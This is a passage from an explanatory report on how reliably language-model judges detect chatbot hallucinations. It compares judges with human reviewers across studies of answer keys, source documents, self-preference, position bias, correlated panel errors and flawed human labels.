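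In the study's main experiments, the same procedure discarded about 3% of answers to TriviaQA questions but 18% to 25% of answers to SQuAD questions. SQuAD's answer keys come from particular passages, which the models in this study didn't see, so some of their answers may have been true but different from the key. An incomplete answer key can therefore cause false alarms even when the answers are short.

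### Long tasks with an answer key

Reference answers can keep the judge's check short even when the conversation is long. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks of about 33 requests each, in which later requests depended on earlier results. Each request had a reference answer. Three annotators each marked 150 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they agreed with the judge on 93.1% of them (kappa 0.86).

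Here, by contrast, the judge erred more often by passing answers than by rejecting them. It passed 22 answers that people rejected and rejected 9 that people accepted. Many reference answers in this benchmark contain several numbers, such as a ranked list with a score for each item, so a judge may overlook one wrong figure among several right ones.

*AMA-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about agents' long work histories, where the judge matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. In both studies, the annotators saw only the question, the reference answer and the response, so the results don't measure how well a judge would do if it had to read the whole history and find the mistake itself.

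### Claims checked against a source

Most of what a shop's chatbot writes has no answer key, so an automated judge has to compare each claim with a document. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, tested this on 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. For each claim, three automated judges received the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, and decided whether the video supported the claim. Two people checked some of the same claims.

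| Agreement with each judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator (102 claims)** | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| **Second annotator (101 claims)** | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

The annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. The two rows are based on different claims, so the lower figures in the first row could be due to either the claims or the annotators.

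Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to its stricter treatment of exaggeration. Grok 4.1 Fast passed 14 claims that the same annotator rejected. Over the full set, GPT-5.2 flagged between 12% and 19% of claims, depending on the subject, while the other two flagged between 4% and 7%. A shop could therefore double or triple its measured hallucination rate by changing only the judge.

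Gemini 3 Flash flagged only about 5% of all claims, but the researchers chose a sample in which it had flagged about half. A random sample of 100 would have contained about five flagged claims, too few to show whether the flags were right. If 5% of claims are unsupported, even a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 95% of the time.

But balancing the sample leaves fewer claims in which to find the judge's misses. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged all 46 claims that the second annotator found unsupported, so its recall in this sample was perfect. The annotator found no errors in the 50 claims it had passed, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 7% among passed claims.

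Gemini 3 Flash passes about 95 of every 100 claims in the full set. If 7% of the passed claims were unsupported, it would miss six or seven hallucinations for every four or five it caught, a recall of only about 40%. Its true recall is probably higher, but to measure a judge's recall, a team has to label many claims that the judge passed.

### Procedural errors planted in conversations

Procedural errors often leave a judge with no claim to check. If a user asks to book an apartment viewing and the agent asks about their budget, as if the user were still searching, the question contains no statement that could be false. If the agent instead skips a required question, the judge has no sentence to examine.

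To study these errors, Burdisso and colleagues planted them in DialFork at points chosen in advance. They first had two copies of a language model play a user and an agent with a written workflow, and kept 2,134 conversations in which the agent was told to follow the workflow. They then reran each conversation with the same random seed, which fixes a program's random choices, so the opening came out almost word for word the same. Just before a chosen turn, they gave the agent a faulty instruction, such as to skip steps or pursue another goal. They used four kinds of fault at four positions, producing 16 faulty versions of each original.

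Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations. They first rated how well the agent followed the workflow, before learning whether anything was wrong with the conversation. They then read an instruction and judged whether the agent had carried it out and, if so, from which turn. Some instructions were decoys that the agent had never received. The volunteers confirmed 91% of the real instructions. In conversations with no planted fault, they confirmed 8% of the decoys. When they confirmed a real instruction, they placed its start within one turn of the correct one 77% of the time.

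Burdisso and colleagues then tried 13 versions of an automated judge on three of the five tasks the volunteers had covered. They chose one based on Qwen3.6-35B and tested it on the other two. The figures below measure agreement on the 25 test conversations that more than one person had judged. Like kappa, they correct for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Judge and annotator | Two annotators |
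|---|---|---|
| **Did the agent carry out the instruction?** | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| **How well did it follow the workflow?** | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| **At which turn did the fault start?** | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But 25 conversations are too few to establish that the judge did better on the first two questions, since the 95% confidence interval for the annotators' agreement of 0.59 alone runs from 0.28 to 0.86.

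The first question also told the judge which fault to look for, an advantage that a shop's judge may not have. When Qwen3.6-35B had to find any departure from the workflow it was given, it flagged 97% of the faulty conversations but also 54% of the sound ones. When the researchers asked about a specific decoy instruction, it wrongly confirmed only 2% of the decoys in sound conversations. A shop would therefore do better to ask the judge whether the chatbot checked the order number before granting a refund than to ask whether it did anything wrong.

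The planted faults may also be easier to notice than real ones, because the agent keeps following the faulty instruction until the end of the conversation. A real chatbot might skip one check and then continue correctly.

### Medical conversations

Medical studies compare automated judges with specialists, but most don't measure whether statements are true. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared GPT-4o's ratings of how safely chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. GPT-4o and the clinician gave the same rating in 1,118 of 1,350 comparisons (82.8%).

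GPT-4o underestimated the potential for harm in 61 comparisons and overestimated it in 53. These errors nearly cancel, so the average rating could look accurate even though individual ratings were wrong. In 46 of the 53 overestimates, GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" where the clinician chose "best practice", the opposite end of the scale. The study also compared several judges with the clinicians' consensus, which identified 106 cases of high potential harm. GPT-5.2 identified 90 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82.

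Agreement was higher in two other studies. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether chatbots give in when patients press them to agree with something unsafe. Two human annotators and a judge labelled 100 five-turn conversations, with an average agreement of 92.5%. This average includes the agreement between the two annotators, so it doesn't show how closely the judge matched either of them. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which used real patients' questions about surgery, the judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Both used the same four clearly defined categories.

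An automated judge that agrees with clinicians on one criterion may disagree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, because agreement on whether an answer is complete is weak evidence of agreement on whether the treatment is appropriate.

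### Does agreement fall when the judge has to read more?

The table lists the main results and HalluHard's citation check, roughly in order of how much the judge has to read and interpret.

| Check | What the judge compares | Judge and people agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer or refusal** | One short answer | 100% of 200 |
| **TriviaQA** | Short answer and answer key | 99% of 100 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Short answer and answer key | 95.3% of 1,853 |
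| **Data analysis** | Longer answer and answer key | 93.1% of 450 |
| **HalluHard's citations** | Claim and full source | 87.9% of about 120 |
| **Video claims** | Claim and transcript | 80–95% of about 100 per annotator |
| **Suicide risk** | Whole conversation and rating scale | 82.8% of 1,350 |

Agreement decreases from the top of the table to the bottom, but the studies also used different judges and chose cases differently. Length alone can't explain the pattern. Even if the two annotators in MedPRESS always agreed with each other, the judge's average agreement with them on whole conversations would be about 89%, slightly higher than in HalluHard's check of single claims. HalluDetect's result on legal conversations might belong near the bottom, since people rejected nearly half of its flags, but Anaokar and colleagues reported precision and recall instead of agreement.

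None of these studies gave the same judge the same question with both short and long material, which would be a fair test. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of chatbots that explain other programs' predictions, does compare several questions within one experiment. The judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a reply was faithful to a tool's output. It also agreed with them about 90% of the time on whether a user's question depended on earlier turns when the conversation was about sentiment analysis, but only 76.6% of the time when it was about predicting heart rates. The judge had to consider earlier turns in both cases, so the subject made a difference too.

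Agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply. On replies where all five agreed, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.63 on a graded scale.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots whose users disagree with them. The judge had to choose one of four descriptions of what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people, which suggests the judge was about as good as a second person. But when the two people agreed on a description, the judge chose the same one only 44.9% of the time. This match rate rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four descriptions to two, that the chatbot kept its claim or that it dropped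 it.

An automated judge can agree with human reviewers as often as the reviewers agree with each other and still make mistakes that people don't. A team can look for such mistakes by checking whether the judge gives the same verdict in cases where its reviewers agree.

### What a single percentage hides

An agreement rate depends on how many of the test cases are easy. Suppose the shop's judge agrees with people on 99% of claims about delivery dates, which it can look up, and on 70% of claims about how the refund policy applies to an unusual order. Its overall agreement is about 96% if 90 of 100 test claims are about delivery dates, but about 85% if only half are. The shop should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of claim.

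The percentage also gives a missed hallucination and a false alarm the same weight. In the TruthfulQA and data-analysis tests, about half the answers were wrong, and the agreement rates were only two percentage points apart. Suppose a missed error costs the shop £50 and a false alarm costs £1 of staff time. The judge's mistakes would cost about £150 per 1,000 answers at the judge's error rates from TruthfulQA, but about £2,460 at those from the data-analysis test, where the judge missed far more wrong answers.

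An agreement rate counts every difference from the human label as the judge's mistake, even if the person was wrong. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) collected medical labels from several annotators and a judge, then had medical experts help settle the disagreements. The judge flagged possible errors that annotators had missed, but it also missed some that they had caught. The agreement rate also goes up when a judge and a person miss the same hallucination.

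## What mistakes do language-model judges make systematically?

A judge makes some mistakes every time it grades the same kind of statement. If it always accepts invented postage prices, testing a shop's chatbot on ten thousand conversations instead of ten will give a more precise hallucination rate, but the rate will still be too low.

In most research on these recurring mistakes, judges choose the better of two answers or rank several. In hallucination testing, they decide whether a single claim is true or supported. A bias found in the first task may be weaker or absent in the second. For example, a judge that reads only one answer can't favour whichever answer comes first.

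### Judging without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, ran the same judges with and without the source on seven public datasets. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieves three passages and replies that it can't determine the cost from them. A judge that read only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge also read the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Nothing in the reply's fluent, cautious wording reveals the mistake.

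The researchers then had three judges check 1,100 claims, half of them unsupported. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Without the source documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With the documents, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it still scored lower than the cheapest judge did with them.

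A judge without the source can also flag too many correct sentences. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the wrong ones and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong ones and 31% of the correct ones.

The judge may need only a small part of the source. On 166 answers to users' questions, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Its recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the researchers had set in advance. The recall figures also depend on a small language model, which decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked.

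Finding those few sentences can itself go wrong. When the researchers gave the judge everything except the relevant 11%, false alarms nearly tripled. In another test, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source and 20.9 with the source for a different question. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. A shop that is unsure which policy page applies should therefore give the judge several pages rather than guess at one.

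Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each error it reports helps a little. In a single run with one judge, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer when the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for every error, and recall fell by half a point. The rule suits contradictions better than inventions, because if a chatbot invents a free courier service, the shop's documents may contain no sentence for the judge to cite.

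Giving the judge more reference material can make its judgments worse. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. Two good summaries of an article select different facts, and the judge apparently flagged sentences because the reference summary didn't contain them. References did help on questions with a single right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no evidence, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. The shop can therefore give the judge a reference answer for a return on day 31, but a sample reply to a rambling complaint could make its judgments worse.

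### Acting on an uninformed judge's complaints

Some developers send the judge's complaints back to the chatbot and have it revise its answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this using requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The original answers met 84% of these requirements. After the model revised them to satisfy a judge that had not seen the requirements, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no complaints, they met 87%. The judge's complaints led the model to meet 90 requirements it had previously missed and break 331 it had previously met.

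That judge saw only the answer, but most companies would give a judge more. In a follow-up on 300 answers, the judge also saw the user's request with the requirements removed, much as it would if a company kept those requirements in the chatbot's hidden instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points.

The harm was less clear elsewhere. On factual questions, complaints from a judge without the supporting text lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, but a bare instruction to revise lowered it to 74%. On arithmetic, a fall from 88% to 85% could be due to chance. Feedback from a judge that saw the evidence did not always improve accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as this judge, accuracy rose by one point on the factual questions and fell by two on arithmetic. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose by about 16 and 6 points, respectively.

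The researchers drew many of their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They set numerical targets before running the experiments, and the results met only 32 of the 81 they tested. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The main result that held up was the difference between judges that had the source and judges that didn't, which doesn't depend on the theory.

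### When the judge's own knowledge gets in the way

A judge can have the right document and still grade answers by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. If the reference named the wrong goalkeeper, an answer naming that same goalkeeper should have passed.

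On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers used an unrelated answer as the reference, and by 22 points when they used a plausible false one. The judges' most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the reference. GPT-5, a newer model, lost at most 2.8 points in any of the tests.

Changing the prompt was a weaker remedy. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but telling it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The judges performed well when the new reference agreed with their own answer, which suggests that they could do the task and failed because the reference conflicted with that answer. The losses were also smaller for fast-changing facts, for which the judges probably favored their own answers less strongly.

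A judge model is unlikely to have learned a small shop's refund period, but it may well have learned a famous manufacturer's guarantee. If the guarantee has since changed, the judge could reject a correct statement of the new terms even when given the updated document. The shop can check for this by changing a well-known fact in a test document and seeing which version the judge follows.

Without a document, the judge can rely only on its training. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. How well a judge performs in this situation depends heavily on the model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, some from mathematics, programming and other subjects where one answer was objectively correct.

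| Judge's choice matches the human label | Pairs where experts stated a preference | Pairs with an objectively correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 66% |
| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 67% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 84% | 81% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 85% | 96% |

The four judges score about the same in the first column. In the second, two of them score closer to 50%, the score expected from guessing, than to the best judge's score.

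A judge's ignorance can also be concentrated in one category of question. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer questions or abstain, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, but this was not visible in its overall accuracy and abstention rates. Yue studied training, but a judge's overall agreement rate can hide the same kind of gap in a test.

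The customer's question can mislead a judge that has no evidence. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it read only the answer and 54% when it also read the question. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade the given answer against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not fully explain the difference.

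### Preference for its own and related models' answers

In their 2023 study of language models as judges, Zheng and colleagues reported signs that judges favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model may rank its answer first simply because the answer is best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

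self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which. The models also scored every answer from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. In the rankings, a model placed its own answer an average of 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did.

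| Judge | Places closer to first than other judges put its answer | Points above or below other judges' scores for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but most of that result was deserved rather than favouritism, because the other judges also ranked its answers highest. GPT-5.6 Terra moved its own answers up by more than two places while giving them lower scores than other judges did, presumably because it scored everyone else's answers lower still. A bias in ranking therefore doesn't show that a judge will pass too many answers when it marks them one at a time.

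Hiding who wrote each answer did not prevent the bias, which shrank by only 0.09 places when the researchers revealed the names. Removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26 places. It was smaller in conversations with a simulated patient, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rate their own answers differently than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

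Judges' preference for their own answers can extend to answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four older open-weight families judged pairs of answers, never including their own. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, word by word. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, so judges may partly be favouring text that resembles what they would have written.

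Other researchers have found less bias towards a judge's own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable family preference once differences in answer quality are removed. Because the bias varies, a shop can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

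*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to hallucination testing, because its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts that a program could check. The researchers looked only at outputs that had actually failed a requirement. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

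For simple writing instructions, such as using no commas, most ratios were slightly above 1. Only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear bias, and the larger of their ratios was 1.30. The bias was much stronger on the same instructions when judges chose between two outputs. In programming, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although 97% of all its verdicts were right. The same ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78.

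GPT-5 could have produced that result without recognizing its own work. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may make the same mistake when checking the program. A chatbot and a judge built on the same model could also misread an ambiguous refund rule in the same way. But the judges in these two tests did not compare factual claims with a source, so the size of this bias in a hallucination check is unknown.

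### Length, confident wording and citations

In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it. Some of this advantage may be fair, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and whether any of their 21 judges chose it, with correlations below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship, but they warn that they used only one set of instructions. Evidence from choices and rankings therefore doesn't settle whether current judges overrate long answers.

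Checking claims one at a time prevents much of this bias, because extra sentences can't improve the verdict on an unsupported claim. But the extraction step has to keep the chatbot's qualifiers. If the chatbot says "refunds usually take ten days" and the judge receives only "refunds take ten days", the judge may flag a claim the chatbot didn't make.

Judges may also penalize answers that express uncertainty. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which judges favoured neatly formatted answers and answers without expressions of uncertainty. Hedging may also affect true-or-false marking, since many of the correct answers that the judge rejected in the TruthfulQA test described earlier were hedged. If the shop rewards its chatbot for such a judge's approval, the chatbot may learn to sound certain when it should say that it doesn't know. The shop can guard against this by including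 correct but cautious answers when it checks the judge.

Judges can also be misled by citations they don't open. Ansari and colleagues' judges rated the quality of an answer's sources from the answer alone, so a made-up reference to a respected journal could have earned points. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello audited claims that cited videos and found that outright contradictions were less common than exaggerations and exact details missing from the video. A precise percentage with a citation can look well supported even when the source doesn't contain it. HalluHard's judge opens the cited sources, and a shop whose chatbot links to its policy pages needs a judge that does the same.

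### Answer order, prompt wording and repeated runs

If the shop has a judge compare replies from two versions of its chatbot side by side, the order of the replies can affect which one wins. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders. The share of wins for the reply shown first differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

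The older models in Awuni and colleagues' study did much worse, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Judging each pair in both orders and counting reversed verdicts as ties cancels the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of calls and, with judges like these, turns more than half the comparisons into ties. A judge that checks a single claim avoids position bias.

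The wording of the prompt affects the judge's errors in both kinds of task. When Kumar and colleagues asked whether an answer met every requirement in the instruction, instead of whether it was good, the share of satisfied requirements that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 55% to 41%. Giving the judge a list of 25 types of requirement was less successful, raising recall by 7.7 points but the false-alarm rate by 19 points. The longer list of errors in ChatChecker's prompt led to a similar trade-off. After changing a judge's prompt, the shop should measure the judge's errors again before comparing new results with old ones.

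A judge may give different verdicts when the same prompt is run more than once. Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons three to five times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, 16 judges averaged 0.943 on pairs where experts had stated a preference and 0.911 on pairs with an objectively correct answer. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

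Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces this variation. If the judge wrongly flags a correct claim in 10% of independent runs, a majority of three runs will flag it 2.8% of the time. Counting the claim as a hallucination whenever any of the three runs flags it would instead raise the false-alarm rate to 27%.

Running a judge repeatedly can't correct a mistake that it makes almost every time. If it wrongly flags a claim in 90% of runs, the majority verdict from three runs will be wrong 97% of the time. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was the most consistent of the judges tested for repeatability, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest bias towards one position.

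### When one model family plays every part

The chatbot, the simulated user and the judge can all lack the same information, so none of them catches the resulting error. Suppose a brand has cut its kettle guarantee from two years to one, but all three models were trained on the old terms. The chatbot says the guarantee lasts two years, and the simulated customer has no reason to question that. The judge finds nothing about guarantees in the shop's documents and accepts the claim because it matches what the judge was trained on.

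Habits shared by a related simulated customer, chatbot and judge can cause similar problems. The simulated customer may write in a style that the chatbot handles unusually well, and the judge may then favour the replies because their style is familiar. If the simulated customer also tends to excuse the chatbot's mistakes, the measures of realism discussed earlier may not detect it.

Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to play a fan and to judge the conversations. The five chatbots imitated performers, and the judge rated qualities such as speaking style and memory from 1 to 5. Of its 30 ratings, 27 were 5s and three were 4s. The researchers had expected one chatbot, an automatically generated character, to do worse than the others, but its ratings were just as high.

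When a very small model played the fan, some ratings fell to 1. But that model often wrote nonsense, so the drop doesn't show that sharing a model inflated the scores. The researchers say they couldn't confirm the ratings without human reviewers. To separate the causes, a team would need to test the same chatbots with related and unrelated simulated users, have both kinds of judge read every transcript, and compare the verdicts with human labels.

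### Adding judges and changing the model family

Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of self-preference, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven families. In the main test, each judge read a text and decided whether a second statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

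If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of claims would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, but on about 17% if their errors had a correlation of 0.391.

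The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of texts, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes hardly helped. A panel is still useful because a shop doesn't know which judge is best until people have labelled some of its claims. Without a panel, it could end up relying on the weakest judge, which was right only 64% of the time in the main test.

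Language-model judges can all agree and still be wrong. When all nine judges in Kohli's study agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and all nine were wrong on about 5% of all items. A team that sends only split verdicts to human reviewers would miss these errors, so reviewers should also read a sample of the claims that every judge passed. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so errors may be rarer on clear-cut policy questions.

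Panels are more useful against self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

Majority voting also affects how strict a panel of judges is. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's study, the two more lenient of the three judges agreed with each other on more than 96% of claims. A majority vote would therefore almost always have followed them, whether or not the stricter judge, GPT-5.2, was right about the exaggerations it flagged.

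Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts and a judge decides which has the better case. Kumar and colleagues discuss two studies from 2024 that tested this on a reading-comprehension task, where only some judges could read the underlying article. Those studies don't establish how many hallucinations a debate would catch in a chatbot's transcripts, or how many false alarms it would raise. Debate could help if one side quoted a policy sentence that a single judge would have overlooked. It would help less if neither model had the right page, and a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict could make the judge less accurate.

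A judge that isn't a general language model may be more independent. Kumar and colleagues built one that uses a small entailment model to link each claim to sentences in the source. On 390 answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 91.5% with the same source. But it wrongly flagged 92% of correct summaries, which paraphrase heavily. A shop could use such a model as a second check on prices, dates and limits that its chatbot repeats almost word for word, but not on answers that explain its policies in new words.

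## How reliable are the human reviewers?

When human reviewers overlook a hallucination that the judge catches, the judge's correct flag counts as a false alarm.

*Beyond Majority Vote* shows how badly unreliable human reviews can distort a test. The researchers collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, including 140 in which they had told the chatbot to insert an error. Medical professionals, healthcare students and AI researchers reviewed the answers section by section. Among the sections read by several people, the reviewers agreed on 1,339 but called only six of those wrong. Measured against these labels, a judge built on GPT-5 had a precision of 2%.

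The researchers then gave general practitioners 834 sections that showed some sign of an error, usually a flag from one reviewer or from the judge. The same judge had a precision of 90% when measured against labels that included the practitioners' verdicts. It had found 71% of the errors, while a single first reviewer had found only 21%. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the sections partly by using its flags. But new runs of the same judge found 67%, and a judge built on Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%.

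The 21% figure probably understates the first reviewers' reliability somewhat. Their instructions said they didn't need to verify references, while the practitioners could count an invented publication as an error. The practitioners reported errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments from the reviewers and the judge, and in 85% afterwards, when the follow-up question told them to assume the comments were correct.

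The researchers repeated the exercise on 124 sections of MedExpert, a set of medical answers that specialists had already labelled. The judge had raised 65 flags where the specialists had marked no error, and the new reviewers upheld 51 of them. The specialists had marked 59 errors that the judge had not flagged, and the new reviewers upheld only 32 of those. Here too, the new reviewers used a broader definition of an error than the specialists had.

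### Reopening old labels

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined QAGS-C and SummEval, two older collections of news summaries that experts had already checked against the articles. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries again. Two of the researchers then reviewed summaries on which the models and the old label did not all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

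The final verdict was a hallucination in 82.9% of the QAGS-C cases and 73.0% of the SummEval cases. The two adjudicators agreed with each other in 87.8% and 83% of cases. The published percentages also show how often they overturned the old labels:

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Old label "consistent", new label "hallucination"** | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| **Old label "hallucination", new label "consistent"** | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

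The experts apparently missed many hallucinations and raised some false alarms. Some of the SummEval reversals may come from a strict counting rule that treated a summary as a hallucination if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency.

The new labels also have a weakness, because the adjudicators saw each model's reason and the exact words it objected to. The final verdict was a hallucination in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model had marked a passage, but in only 13 of the 40 where neither had and only the old label reported an error. Marking a passage makes a real error easier to find, but it also encourages readers to object to wording they would otherwise have accepted. Nobody judged the same summaries without the models' remarks, so the study can't separate these effects. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, it was put to a vote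 in which the models had two of the five votes.

### SAFE against crowd raters

Google DeepMind's SAFE, which checks statements by searching the web, led to an early claim that machines could check facts better than people. In 2024 its developers compared its verdicts on 16,011 facts with human ratings that, according to The Decoder, came from an earlier dataset. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE matched the human ratings on 72% of the facts and was judged right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. The article doesn't say who judged those disagreements or whether they knew which verdict was SAFE's.

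If SAFE and the raters were always right when they agreed, these figures imply that SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters at most 79%. But the sample included only disagreements, so it can't show how often both made the same mistake. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, since SAFE had not been compared with professional fact-checkers.

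SAFE did much worse on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-4.1 on 621 claims from long AI-written research reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly, slightly less than the roughly 59% it would have scored by calling every claim supported. It recognized only 41% of the supported claims, because methods like SAFE tend to reject a claim when the search snippets don't contain the evidence. The 2024 result may therefore hold only for simpler facts.

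### Why reviewers miss hallucinations

Some reviewers don't know the subject. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients could not tell the difference in accuracy between ChatGPT's and medical experts' answers about inflammatory bowel disease.

Even reviewers who know the subject can miss many errors. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed research questions in their own fields and then checked AI-written reports on them. The claims they checked included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. If any rejection of a false claim counted as correct, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many claims that contained planted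 errors.

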